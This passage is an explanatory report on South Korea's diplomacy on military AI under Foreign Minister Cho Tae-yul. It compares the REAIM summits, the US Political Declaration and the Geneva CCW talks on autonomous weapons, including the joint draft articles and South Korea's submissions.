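# South Korea's military AI diplomacy under Cho Tae-yul: REAIM, the US Political Declaration and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

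## What were the three sets of talks, and what was Cho Tae-yul's part in them?

Cho Tae-yul was South Korea's foreign minister from January 2024 to July 2025. During his term, Seoul hosted the second summit in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, where governments, companies, academics and civil society groups discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. South Korea had also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of guidelines that the United States drew up. And it took part in the only one of the three efforts that could lead to new law, the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets in Geneva under an arms treaty to discuss weapons that choose their own targets.

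### Binding rules, voluntary norms and autonomous weapons

A binding instrument is a treaty or protocol that creates duties under international law for the states that join it. A voluntary norm is a standard of conduct that governments endorse politically but have no legal duty to follow, though a government that ignores one may embarrass itself and annoy its partners.

International humanitarian law, the existing law of armed conflict, requires armies that use AI to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, as it does with any other weapon. Governments disagree about whether AI also needs new laws.

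They also have to decide which machines they are talking about. Suppose an intelligence unit receives more reports than its analysts can read, and an AI tool ranks the reports by urgency. People still read the reports and decide what to do. The tool can contribute to a disaster, for example by ranking too low the one report that places civilians in a building, but it doesn't attack anything itself. Specialists call this kind of military AI decision support. Now suppose a soldier launches a drone over an area, and the drone's software finds a vehicle, classifies it as a target and strikes it without anyone confirming the choice. The drone is an autonomous weapon, which means that once someone has activated it, it can select and attack targets without further human action.

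For about a decade, governments mostly discussed weapons like the drone. Since 2023 they have also discussed tools like the ranking software, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. Reported uses of AI in Gaza and Ukraine made the wider subject urgent.

States have never agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, the UN's name for these weapons, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Overview of the issue of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023). In 2024 most states in Geneva supported a working description close to the one above. Palayer and Bruun report that states still could not adopt it because they disagreed over how to describe the human role, which systems to cover and whether to include the word "lethal".

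### How the three forums work

| | REAIM | Political Declaration | Group of Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The Netherlands, with South Korea as co-host, in 2023 | The United States, in 2023 | The members of the arms treaty, in 2016 |
| Subject | Military AI in general | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
| Who takes part | States, companies, academics, civil society | States | Members of the treaty; others may attend |
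| How it decides | Each state chooses whether to support the closing document | Each state chooses whether to endorse the text | Consensus |
| Legal force | None | None | None for its reports; a new protocol would bind the states that join it |

A REAIM summit is a large conference that ends with a document each government can choose to support, and no government can block it for the others. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) that the Seoul summit had three plenary panels and 47 breakout sessions, and that Korean companies showed their military AI products in the hotel lobby. China, India and Israel all attended but did not support the final document, according to Palayer and Bruun. The hosts also decide whom to invite, and they left Russia out because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

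The Political Declaration is mainly a text, though it also serves as a forum. It was a US document, not a product of the REAIM summit in The Hague, where the United States unveiled it on 16 February 2023. Few states endorsed the first version, and the United States revised it before relaunching it in November. Among other changes, the revision dropped a provision on nuclear command and control.

The Declaration adds no obligation under international law, as Steene and Jenks (2023) point out in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped develop the Declaration. They also explain that the phrase "military AI capabilities" covers payroll and recruitment software as well as weapons and decision support. Endorsing states promise to implement ten measures and to keep meeting. They held their first plenary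 in Washington in March 2024 and formed three working groups there. By the end of that year, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration.

The Group of Experts is older than either and works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols. The treaty has five protocols, and governments in Geneva have been arguing about whether to add another on autonomous weapons. The discussion began in 2013, when the treaty's members responded to a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, by scheduling an informal meeting of experts for the following year. Two more informal meetings followed, and in 2016 the members set up the Group, according to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. Every party to the treaty is a member of the Group. States outside the treaty, international organisations, civil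 society and academics may attend, according to UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts*.

The most important rule in the Geneva talks is consensus. Under the CCW a single objecting state can block a decision, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The members still adopted 11 guiding principles in 2019, but two years later the Group met for 20 days and adopted no substantive report. In 2023 the members gave it a new task, to formulate elements of "an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

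The Group worked on that task throughout Cho's time in office. It held formal sessions in March and August 2024 and, according to UNODA, in early March 2025.

At a review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The treaty's 128 countries will continue talks until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). They have not settled whether the outcome will be legally binding. A Reuters story published by CNA, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), attributed this to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

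### The Hague, February 2023

South Korea and the Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It was one of the measures to carry out an accord that President Yoon Suk Yeol and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had signed in Seoul in November 2022, as Kang (2023) reported in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*. Eighty government delegations attended. Vestner and François-Blouin's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* puts total attendance at roughly 2,000 people, including researchers, companies and civil society groups.

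Park Jin, Cho's predecessor, was the South Korean minister there. At the closing ceremony, he presented South Korea as a leading Asian nation in AI development and linked the subject to the Yoon government's wish for a digital order that promotes freedom and human rights. He added that the subject was especially important for a country facing North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. He then announced that South Korea would host the second summit in cooperation with the Netherlands, and cited its experience with the Nuclear Security Summit in 2012 and the Conference on Cyberspace in 2013. Kang reported that Joanne Doornewaard, the Dutch ambassador in Seoul, saw the partnership as an example of how small and medium-sized countries can start an international discussion.

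The summit produced a 25-point Call to Action that commits its supporters to very little. In most of the points they acknowledge, recognise or stress something, for example that AI may reduce harm to civilians, that nobody can fully foresee its effects, or that armies may fall behind if they adopt it too late and do inadvertent harm if they adopt it too early. The firmest passage is probably point 6, in which supporters undertake to work to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when using AI. They also reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight, and invite states to write national strategies. The last point invites all stakeholders to join. Although the document is about military technology, the word "weapon" does not appear anywhere in the text that REAIM published, which shows how far the organisers had moved from the Geneva agenda.

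The Call has no legal force, as the IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* noted at the time. Vestner and François-Blouin put the number of governments backing it at 57, while Kang puts it at 60. They included China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. China presumably found such a mild text easy to accept, but Vestner and François-Blouin doubted at the time how far it would engage with the project afterwards. They had the same doubt about states that want to ban autonomous weapons outright, such as Austria and South Africa.

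South Korea also endorsed the Political Declaration under Park, about two months before Cho became minister. On 13 November 2023 the State Department announced that 45 states besides the United States had endorsed it, and the Republic of Korea is on the list in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Some reports, including The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*, give 46, which matches the list if the United States is counted. Vice President Kamala Harris had announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, so South Korea may have endorsed the declaration some days before the fuller list came out.

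China did not endorse the Declaration. In Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, analysts say Beijing is more interested in multilateral discussion than in limiting its own military options.

### Cho Tae-yul's term and role

Yoon announced Cho as Park's successor on 19 December 2023 and, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Appoints Cho Tae-yeol as New Foreign Minister* (a variant spelling of his name), appointed him on 10 January 2024. The South Korean Foreign Ministry's list of *Former Ministers* dates his term from 12 January 2024 to 18 July 2025. Cho Hyun succeeded him on 19 July, so a quotation from "Foreign Minister Cho" in late 2025 or 2026 is from Cho Hyun.

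Cho Tae-yul joined the foreign service in 1979 and became known for his work on trade. He served twice at South Korea's mission in Geneva, the second time as an ambassador from 2005, and chaired a World Trade Organization dispute panel, according to *Impact Player*, a short profile from the Washington think tank CSIS. He was second vice foreign minister from 2013 to 2016 and ambassador to the United Nations from 2016 to 2019, and then retired. None of the posts listed in the South Korean foreign ministry's career *Profile* was specifically an arms control job, and he had left Geneva years before the talks on autonomous weapons began. He knew how multilateral bargaining works, but he largely inherited the subject of military AI, along with Park's promise to host a summit.

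Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, during Cho's last months in office. Cho opposed the declaration in cabinet and ran foreign policy through the political paralysis that followed, as Snyder (2025) recounts in *South Korean Foreign Policy in a Polarized World*. The Seoul summit took place earlier, in the first year of Cho's term.

The foreign and defence ministries organised that summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Cho opened and closed it. On the second day he also chaired the ministerial roundtable, where representatives of more than 90 states set out their national views and the defence minister, Kim Yong Hyun, gave a keynote speech. By the ministry's count, 61 states supported the summit's non-binding outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, which was endorsed at the closing session. Palayer and Bruun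 give 63 states and date the summit a day later, to 10 and 11 September. The ministry is the better authority on the dates because it helped organise the summit, and the higher number may include states that joined afterwards.

Cho's own words are mostly in the speeches that the ministry publishes under his name and in direct quotations in the press. In his *Inauguration Speech* (2024), which the ministry posted in English, he speaks in the first person, promises to bring economic and security policy closer together, and does not mention AI. Even in the speeches, the wording may not be exactly his, since officials usually help to draft a minister's speeches and the English may be a translation.

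Press releases are weaker evidence of what Cho said. The ministry's release on the Seoul summit says he appreciated the Blueprint as a collective achievement and wanted its principles turned into concrete actions, but this is a paraphrase by ministry staff. The next paragraph of the release describes what "the Korean government", rather than Cho, is determined to do. Statements and working papers from South Korea's diplomats in Geneva also give the government's position, and some predate his appointment, including draft articles that Seoul submitted with the United States and four other countries in March 2023.

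## How did the Seoul summit relate to the US Political Declaration?

Cho did not mention the Political Declaration or the CCW in any of his three speeches at the Seoul summit. The Blueprint for Action links REAIM to both, mostly in paragraph 19.

### Cho's speeches

Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, asked the summit to discuss "three A's": assessment, application and anchoring governance. Assessment meant gaining a balanced understanding of how AI affects international peace and security, which would let governments set "minimum guardrails" to prevent devastating consequences. His examples were that AI must not contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, undermine peace or threaten human civilisation. These limits are very broad, and hardly any government would object to them in public.

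Cho wanted the summit to discuss what "responsible" military AI requires in practice, including legal reviews, safeguards against misuse, and mechanisms to stop autonomous weapons from making "life-and-death decisions without appropriate human oversight". The last of these was the closest he came to the subject of the Geneva talks. He did not say whether such mechanisms should be required by law, and two governments could both accept the word "appropriate" and still disagree about how much oversight is enough.

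Under the last heading, anchoring governance, he called for "agile" arrangements that could keep up with the technology, and argued that states could not build them alone. He saw the mix of participants as REAIM's particular strength. The only other AI agreement he named was the Seoul Declaration, a civilian text from the AI summit in May 2024. He did not mention the US Political Declaration, but the omission is not very significant, because an opening speech is largely for thanking the hosts and setting an agenda, and the United States was not a host.

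In *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), his speech at the evening reception, Cho called for checks and balances "in the form of rules, norms and principles on responsible use" and spoke of creating a "responsible AI regime". "Rules" and "regime" sound more like law than most of what he said at the opening, but he did not say that the rules should be binding.

Cho closed the summit the next day by presenting the Blueprint as a "collective answer to the Call to Action", which tied it to the Hague summit rather than to the US Political Declaration. In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) called the Blueprint a foundation and said the work ahead was to turn principles into concrete actions. He also looked forward to the recommendations of the REAIM Global Commission, an expert body due to report in 2025.

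### The Blueprint and its paragraph 19

The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) has three parts, which match Cho's three A's. The first, paragraphs 1 to 6, covers international security. Supporters recognise that military AI may bring benefits, such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control agreements, and risks, such as arms races and escalation. They list AI-enabled weapons and combat decision support among the uses that deserve attention. They also stress that AI must not help anyone spread weapons of mass destruction and that humans must keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

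Paragraphs 7 to 12 cover implementation. Supporters affirm that international law applies and that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They acknowledge a need for appropriate human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. They commit only to "engaging in further discussions" about developing practical measures such as testing, training and national oversight. They add that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation.

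The remaining eight paragraphs are about future governance. Supporters agree to help developing countries take part, to discuss how armed forces should handle data, and to keep governance "flexible, balanced, and realistic".

In paragraph 19, which is in this last part, supporters "acknowledge developments across multiple initiatives". The paragraph lists REAIM with its regional events and Global Commission, the Political Declaration, the Group of Experts, and discussions in two UN disarmament bodies. Supporters also take note of a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and stress that the initiatives "should be synergistic and complementary".

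A government that disliked the Political Declaration could still support the Blueprint, because the Blueprint acknowledged the Declaration without endorsing it. In the paragraph acknowledging it, the drafters did not specify which forum should deal with which problem, or what should happen if the forums' conclusions conflict.

The paragraph ends with the clause "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". The same words appear in the U.S. State Department's final version of the Political Declaration. This is standard diplomatic language, so the match does not prove that the drafters in Seoul copied it. The clause let both supporters and opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons support the same text without conceding anything in Geneva.

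There is better evidence that the drafters used American work. Reuters' *South Korea summit targets military use of AI* quotes an unnamed senior South Korean official, who said on the summit's first day that NATO, the United States and other countries had already set out principles, and "we tried to find the converging area". The official did not specify which US principles the drafters had consulted, though the Declaration is the obvious candidate. The official also spoke of a "minimum level of guardrails". Cho used nearly the same phrase that day, so it was probably the government's and not his own.

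### The ten measures and the Blueprint

Most of the Declaration's ten measures have some counterpart in the Blueprint.

| Political Declaration | Blueprint for Action |
|---|---|
| A. Armed forces adopt and implement principles for responsible AI | Paragraph 8: national strategies, principles and legislation |
| B. Legal reviews; use of AI to protect civilians | Paragraph 11: legal reviews; paragraph 2: benefits for civilians |
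| C. Senior officials oversee high-consequence uses | Paragraph 10: national oversight, no mention of senior officials |
| D. Steps to minimise unintended bias | Paragraph 9(d): safeguards against bias |
| E. Personnel exercise appropriate care | Nearest is paragraph 9(c), on human responsibility |
| F. Methods, data and documentation that defence staff can audit | Paragraph 9(f): outputs that staff can explain and trace |
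| G. Training, partly to counter automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) | Paragraph 10: training, no mention of automation bias |
| H. Explicit, well-defined uses for each system | None |
| I. Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | Paragraph 10: testing and continuous monitoring |
| J. Safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch a system off | Paragraph 9(d): safeguards, no mention of switching off |

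The two texts differ more than the table suggests, because their supporters promise different things. States that endorse the Declaration undertake to implement the measures, make their commitment public and release appropriate information about what they have done. Supporters of the Blueprint mostly affirm, recognise and stress. The Blueprint is therefore closer to an agenda for diplomats, whereas a defence ministry could use the Declaration as a checklist when it buys a system.

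The ability to switch a system off is one example, although the United States had already softened its own wording on this. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduced the February 2023 version, under which states were to build in the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By November, deactivation had become one example of a suitable safeguard. The United States also removed a line about applying the measures to exports of military AI.

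The Blueprint covers more international security issues than the Declaration. The final Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Washington had dropped its own nuclear provision in the same revision, but the Seoul drafters included the subject in the Blueprint, and the United States supported the result. Only the Blueprint covers the risk of an arms race, keeping military AI away from irresponsible actors, and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that rivals do not misread each other.

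Capacity-building, meaning help for countries with less expertise, also appears only in the Blueprint. The difference was smaller in practice, however. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn refer to capacity-building work done under the Declaration.

### Who supported which text

Endorsements of the Declaration came quickly at first and then slowed. It went from 46 endorsers in November 2023 to 54 by its plenary in March 2024, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Reuters put the number at 55 in August. A month later, the Seoul summit's Blueprint had 61 endorsers.

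These figures mean that at least about six of the Blueprint's supporters had not endorsed the Declaration, even if every endorser of the Declaration also supported the Blueprint. Pakistan and Switzerland are likely examples. Daum News' *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald story, names both as supporters, and neither was on the U.S. State Department's list of November 2023. Kenya was not on that list either, and Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs 'Blueprint' for AI Use in Military* (2024) confirms that it backed the Blueprint. However, nine more states endorsed the Declaration between November and August, and one of these three could have been among them.

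It is harder to name a state that endorsed the Declaration but not the Blueprint, because the Korea Herald story names only nine of the Blueprint's 61 supporters. Without the full list, there is no way to tell which of the Declaration's endorsers did not support the Blueprint.

The multi-stakeholder Seoul summit won support for its Blueprint from a few governments that had not endorsed the US-led Declaration. Pakistan is the most interesting case because it is a nuclear-armed state outside US treaty alliances, yet it accepted a text with a nuclear clause. Kenya's support is less surprising because it co-hosted the summit. The Declaration also drew support from beyond US allies. Its endorsers included Bahrain, Singapore and Austria, and a US official told Breaking Defense in early 2024 that they were not a "usual suspects" list. Some governments may also have preferred the Blueprint because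 it was less demanding.

REAIM did much better than the US Political Declaration at getting governments to attend. The Seoul summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, while the Declaration's plenary drew 161 people from 60 countries. But roughly 30 of the governments in Seoul, including China's, did not support the Blueprint.

### China's refusal

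China had backed the Call to Action in The Hague, and its delegation still attended the ministerial roundtable in Seoul. Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* quotes Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, as saying that "we will never have the whole world on board".

China did not explain why it refused to endorse the Blueprint. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), contains general principles, such as prudence and multilateralism, and a promise to stay "open and constructive". Fox News (2024) noted that Mao gave no reason for the refusal. The state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had hyped the story. It also reported that Ma Shengkun,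 who led the delegation, had encouraged risk assessment and training and warned against an arms race. The Blueprint has similar passages, so China probably objected to something else.

Outsiders have offered several explanations for China's position. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the main reason was the language on human involvement in decisions about nuclear weapons. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) gives two more. Some observers suspected that China wanted to avoid constraints while it competed with the United States to bring AI into its armed forces. China also prefers UN frameworks to agreements it regards as Western-dominated.

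The nuclear explanation fits the sequence of events best. The Hague text, which China accepted, had no nuclear clause, and the Seoul text did. But this can't fully explain China's decisions on REAIM, because China also didn't endorse the next summit's text, which had no nuclear clause. If Beijing mainly wanted UN forums, it would have had a reason to refuse both later texts, but that wouldn't explain its support in The Hague.

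### A Coruña and the end of the Declaration's meetings

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after Cho Tae-yul had left office. SIPRI notes that the organisers had postponed it from September 2025. The summit's outcome document, Pathways to Action, has 28 paragraphs and is more practical than the Blueprint.

REAIM's new text has a paragraph on related initiatives, in which supporters note a report by the UN Secretary-General, two General Assembly resolutions on military AI and the ongoing work of the Group of Experts. They do not mention the Political Declaration there. The paragraph covers developments since the Seoul summit, and the text contains no explanation for the omission. Supporters still describe REAIM as a way to "complement and reinforce parallel initiatives", so the new text keeps the idea behind paragraph 19.

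The A Coruña text is closer in substance to the Declaration than the Blueprint was. It includes defined use cases for which armed forces have tested a system, which roughly matches the Declaration's measure H and had no counterpart in the Blueprint. It also covers audit trails and encourages each government to designate a national focal point, such as a Chief Responsible AI Officer. The similarity doesn't show that the drafters borrowed from the Declaration, since they also drew on the Global Commission's report. The text still omits the ability to switch a system off.

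The nuclear clause disappeared too. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at Singapore's RSIS, argues that this was unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That explanation fits China better than it fits the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, which all supported the clause at the Seoul summit.

Support fell sharply, with 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signing on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 later that month, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45, including South Korea, Pakistan, Kenya and Switzerland. Neither the United States nor China signed, and this is the first REAIM outcome document that neither has endorsed. In the Dawn article,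 a Reuters report, several delegates and other attendees said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that others were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

American policy had changed well before the summit. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI of a kind it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. Just Security reports that the Political Declaration's process stopped with the change of administration in 2025, and Horowitz and Kahn write about its capacity-building in the past tense. Neither account mentions a formal withdrawal, so the endorsements, including South Korea's, presumably still stand, while the meetings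 and working groups meant to carry out the measures have stopped. This work probably ended during Cho's last months in office, less than a year after the Blueprint's supporters had called the initiatives complementary.

Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the capacity-building, and Just Security's article makes a similar proposal for the Declaration's operational work. REAIM's future was also uncertain. According to RSIS, the summit in A Coruña ended without indicating whether there would be another in 2027.

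## What did South Korea argue in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons?

South Korea wanted governments to ban autonomous weapons that could never comply with international humanitarian law, to regulate the others, and to do both in the Group of Experts. Its diplomats said much less about whether the result should be a treaty. They made these arguments in working papers and joint statements, none of which quotes Cho.

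### The position before Cho's term

South Korea has taken part in the Geneva talks since the first informal meeting in 2014. In 2015 its delegation said "we are wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control", because such weapons might malfunction, leave nobody accountable and raise ethical problems.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a treaty, quoted this back to Kang Kyung-wha, then South Korea's foreign minister, in a letter. Two weeks earlier KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, had opened a military AI research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The centre's projects included command systems and object-tracking software. The campaigners had seen reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. They asked the government to explain, and urged it to pass a law against such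 weapons and work towards a binding instrument. The letter doesn't establish what the centre was building.

In 2022 South Korea signed a statement at the General Assembly urging the CCW's members to intensify their work, according to Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems*. The following year it helped write a proposal.

### The joint draft articles

In March 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the Group. The paper is laid out like a treaty, with a preamble and seven numbered articles, and divides weapons into two tiers.

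The first tier covers weapons that no army could ever use lawfully. Under Article 1, nobody may design an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop only weapons whose effects people can anticipate and control well enough to protect civilians as humanitarian law requires.

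Articles 2 to 6 regulate all other autonomous weapons. For example, suppose a drone with several missiles circles over an area for two hours, looks for mobile missile launchers and, without human approval, strikes any it finds. Its operator can limit the area and the time. In trials, its software misidentified one in 50 civilian lorries as a launcher.

A commander wants to send the drone over a remote valley that contains two launchers and about five lorries. On average, the software will mistake 5 × 1/50, or 0.1, lorries for launchers per mission, which is about one mistake in ten missions. Another commander wants to use it beside a motorway with two launchers, where 200 lorries will pass in the two hours. There the software will make 200 × 1/50, or four, such mistakes on average, which is twice the number of launchers.

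The drone probably passes Article 1 because its designers built it for military targets and its operator can limit where it goes. Article 2 allows the commanders to rely on its software only in good faith and with due diligence. Article 3 requires that they intend to strike military targets and that the drone be reliable enough in the circumstances. Article 4 forbids a mission when the commander has judged that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The factors include how many civilians are nearby, how many real targets there are, and how well the software tells them apart. Using the same drone would therefore probably be acceptable for the valley mission but probably not for the motorway mission.

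Under Article 5, which covers precautions, the second commander could wait until the road is empty, shorten the flight or have someone monitor the drone. The article also has a clause that favours autonomous weapons, under which the commander may need to consider using the drone if it would endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage. Under Article 6, the state should train its operators, give them controls they can understand, keep a responsible chain of command and investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

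A cruder drone that attacked any warm engine, with no limit on where it flew, would fail Article 1 because nobody could confine its effects to military targets.

The example also shows how much the sponsors left to the commander. They set no figure for adequate reliability or for excessive harm, so two conscientious officers could reach different decisions about the motorway. Nobody has to approve each strike, or even watch it, because monitoring is only one of the precautions a commander might choose.

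### What the draft articles would change in law

The sponsors wrote in Article 7 that the articles "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". They aimed to clarify existing law and list measures for complying with it. They generally used "must" for what they understood the law to require already, and "should" for practical measures such as testing, legal reviews and training. None of the seven articles covers signature or ratification.

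If the Group had adopted this text unchanged, its members would have had a shared reading of the law and a useful list of good practices, but no new legal duties. Even the prohibitions concern weapons whose use is already illegal. The articles don't rule out a later protocol along the same lines, although the sponsors didn't ask for one.

They attached the Group's own guiding principles and past conclusions, all of which members had accepted by consensus. This was a sensible approach in a consensus forum, but it gave little to governments that think existing law is inadequate, such as Austria. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises Austria's 2024 submission to the UN, which sought a ban on weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and on those that target people in ways that violate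 human dignity. Austria also wanted a treaty to cover uses outside armed conflict, where humanitarian law does not apply. Canada, a sponsor of the draft articles, replied in effect that it was unclear which gaps a new treaty would fill.

The proposal came back in 2024 with ten sponsors. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had joined the original six, according to *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024), a list from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will.

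### South Korea's submission of May 2024

The fullest account of South Korea's position during Cho's term is its submission of 24 May 2024, reproduced in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report on autonomous weapons. South Korea wrote that the joint draft articles defined its "basic position" well. It called the Group "the central and unique forum" for the subject and wanted it to formulate "elements of prohibition and regulation". It neither called for a binding instrument nor rejected one.

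South Korea argued that "a degree of human involvement is not necessarily a requirement" for complying with humanitarian law, since the need for it depends on the case. This was a large shift in emphasis from 2015, when it warned about weapons without meaningful human control. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because a government can distrust a weapon without thinking that the law forbids it. But most others already supported a standard of human control or were moving towards one. The Stop Killer Robots overview counted 36 of 58 submissions in favour of such a standard.

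Less than four months later, at the Seoul summit, Cho called for "appropriate human oversight". That is consistent with the submission if oversight includes decisions people make before a mission, such as where to send the drone and what it may attack. South Korea did ask in May for a responsible chain of human command throughout a weapon's life. Still, anyone who heard only the speech would probably have expected South Korea to take a firmer position in Geneva.

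In the submission, South Korea also mentioned REAIM and the US Political Declaration, and said it wanted such efforts to "complement and work synergistically" with others. Paragraph 19 of the Blueprint has nearly the same wording, so South Korea was already using this formula for autonomous weapons before the summit.

### The November 2024 paper and the UN votes

In its working paper of 15 November, the Republic of Korea (2024) called the Group "the most appropriate forum for developing normative and operational frameworks", a term broad enough to cover a treaty or a set of guidelines. The paper praised the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, for his "rolling text", a draft that he revised as members commented on it, and supported continued work on it. This support mattered because governments negotiating from a draft have to accept or reject specific wording, while the general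 debate that some governments prefer can go on for years without requiring them to do so.

The paper also discussed a possible rival to the Geneva talks, the informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York that the General Assembly was about to approve. States outside the CCW could take part fully in them. South Korea expected the consultations to "contribute to the fulfilment of the mandate" of the Group.

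In December 2024, South Korea voted for the UN General Assembly resolution that set up informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. The resolution passed by 166 votes to three, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN's voting record. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. South Korea had also supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in December 2023, three weeks before Cho took office. The UN's record shows that it passed by 152 votes to four, with 11 abstentions.

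In the 2024 vote, the six original sponsors of the draft articles, including South Korea and the United States, voted for the resolution, while the four newer sponsors abstained. South Korea was therefore not among the most resistant members of the group, though it may still have had reservations about parts of the resolution. States also voted on individual paragraphs, and about 20 abstained on each of paragraphs 7 to 11, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2024* (2024). The totals don't show whether South Korea was one of them.

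South Korea's paper referred readers to a joint explanation of vote for more detail on the consultations. This was probably the one that the United States delivered "on behalf of a group of states". Reaching Critical Will lists no other joint explanation on that resolution, but its list doesn't name the group's members.

A better guide to South Korea's view is a statement it made with 20 other countries when the consultations opened on 12 May 2025, two months before Cho left office. In the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), they argued that a process outside the Group "would take us backwards rather than forwards" because the Group had the military, technical and legal expertise and offered the best chance of a result that every state could accept.

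The United States did not sign this statement, but several European governments did, including Bulgaria. Bulgaria had told the UN a year earlier that it wanted a sixth CCW protocol on autonomous weapons, so a government could defend the Group and still want a treaty. South Korea's support for the Group therefore doesn't show what it thought about binding rules.

South Korea also spoke on its own at the consultations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists it only in the session on the Group's work, not in those on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology or ethics. This fits its view that the New York consultations should support the Geneva talks, though many other delegations also spoke only once.

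### After Cho left office

The Republic of Korea (2025) submitted its next working paper in November 2025, when Cho Hyun was foreign minister. Much of it repeats the 2024 paper word for word, including the phrase "most appropriate forum". The repetition suggests that the position belonged to the ministry more than to either minister, although governments often reuse old text.

With a year left in the Group's mandate, South Korea also urged members to concentrate on that mandate "rather than hastily reaching a one-sided conclusion". It didn't specify whose conclusion it meant, but it was most likely referring to the growing number of states that wanted to begin negotiations.

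By then, 46 countries had declared that the chair's text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. They first made the statement at the Group's September session, and Brazil then submitted it as a working paper, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The campaign named only the four newest members, Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria, so it is unclear whether South Korea was among the other 42. South Korea's own paper does not mention the statement and warns against haste, so its membership seems unlikely.

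South Korea's votes on the later resolutions are also unconfirmed. The Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the UN's record. In 2026, 163 states supported another resolution in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Given such large majorities, South Korea may well have voted yes again, but the totals don't show how each state voted.

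### The 2026 Review Conference

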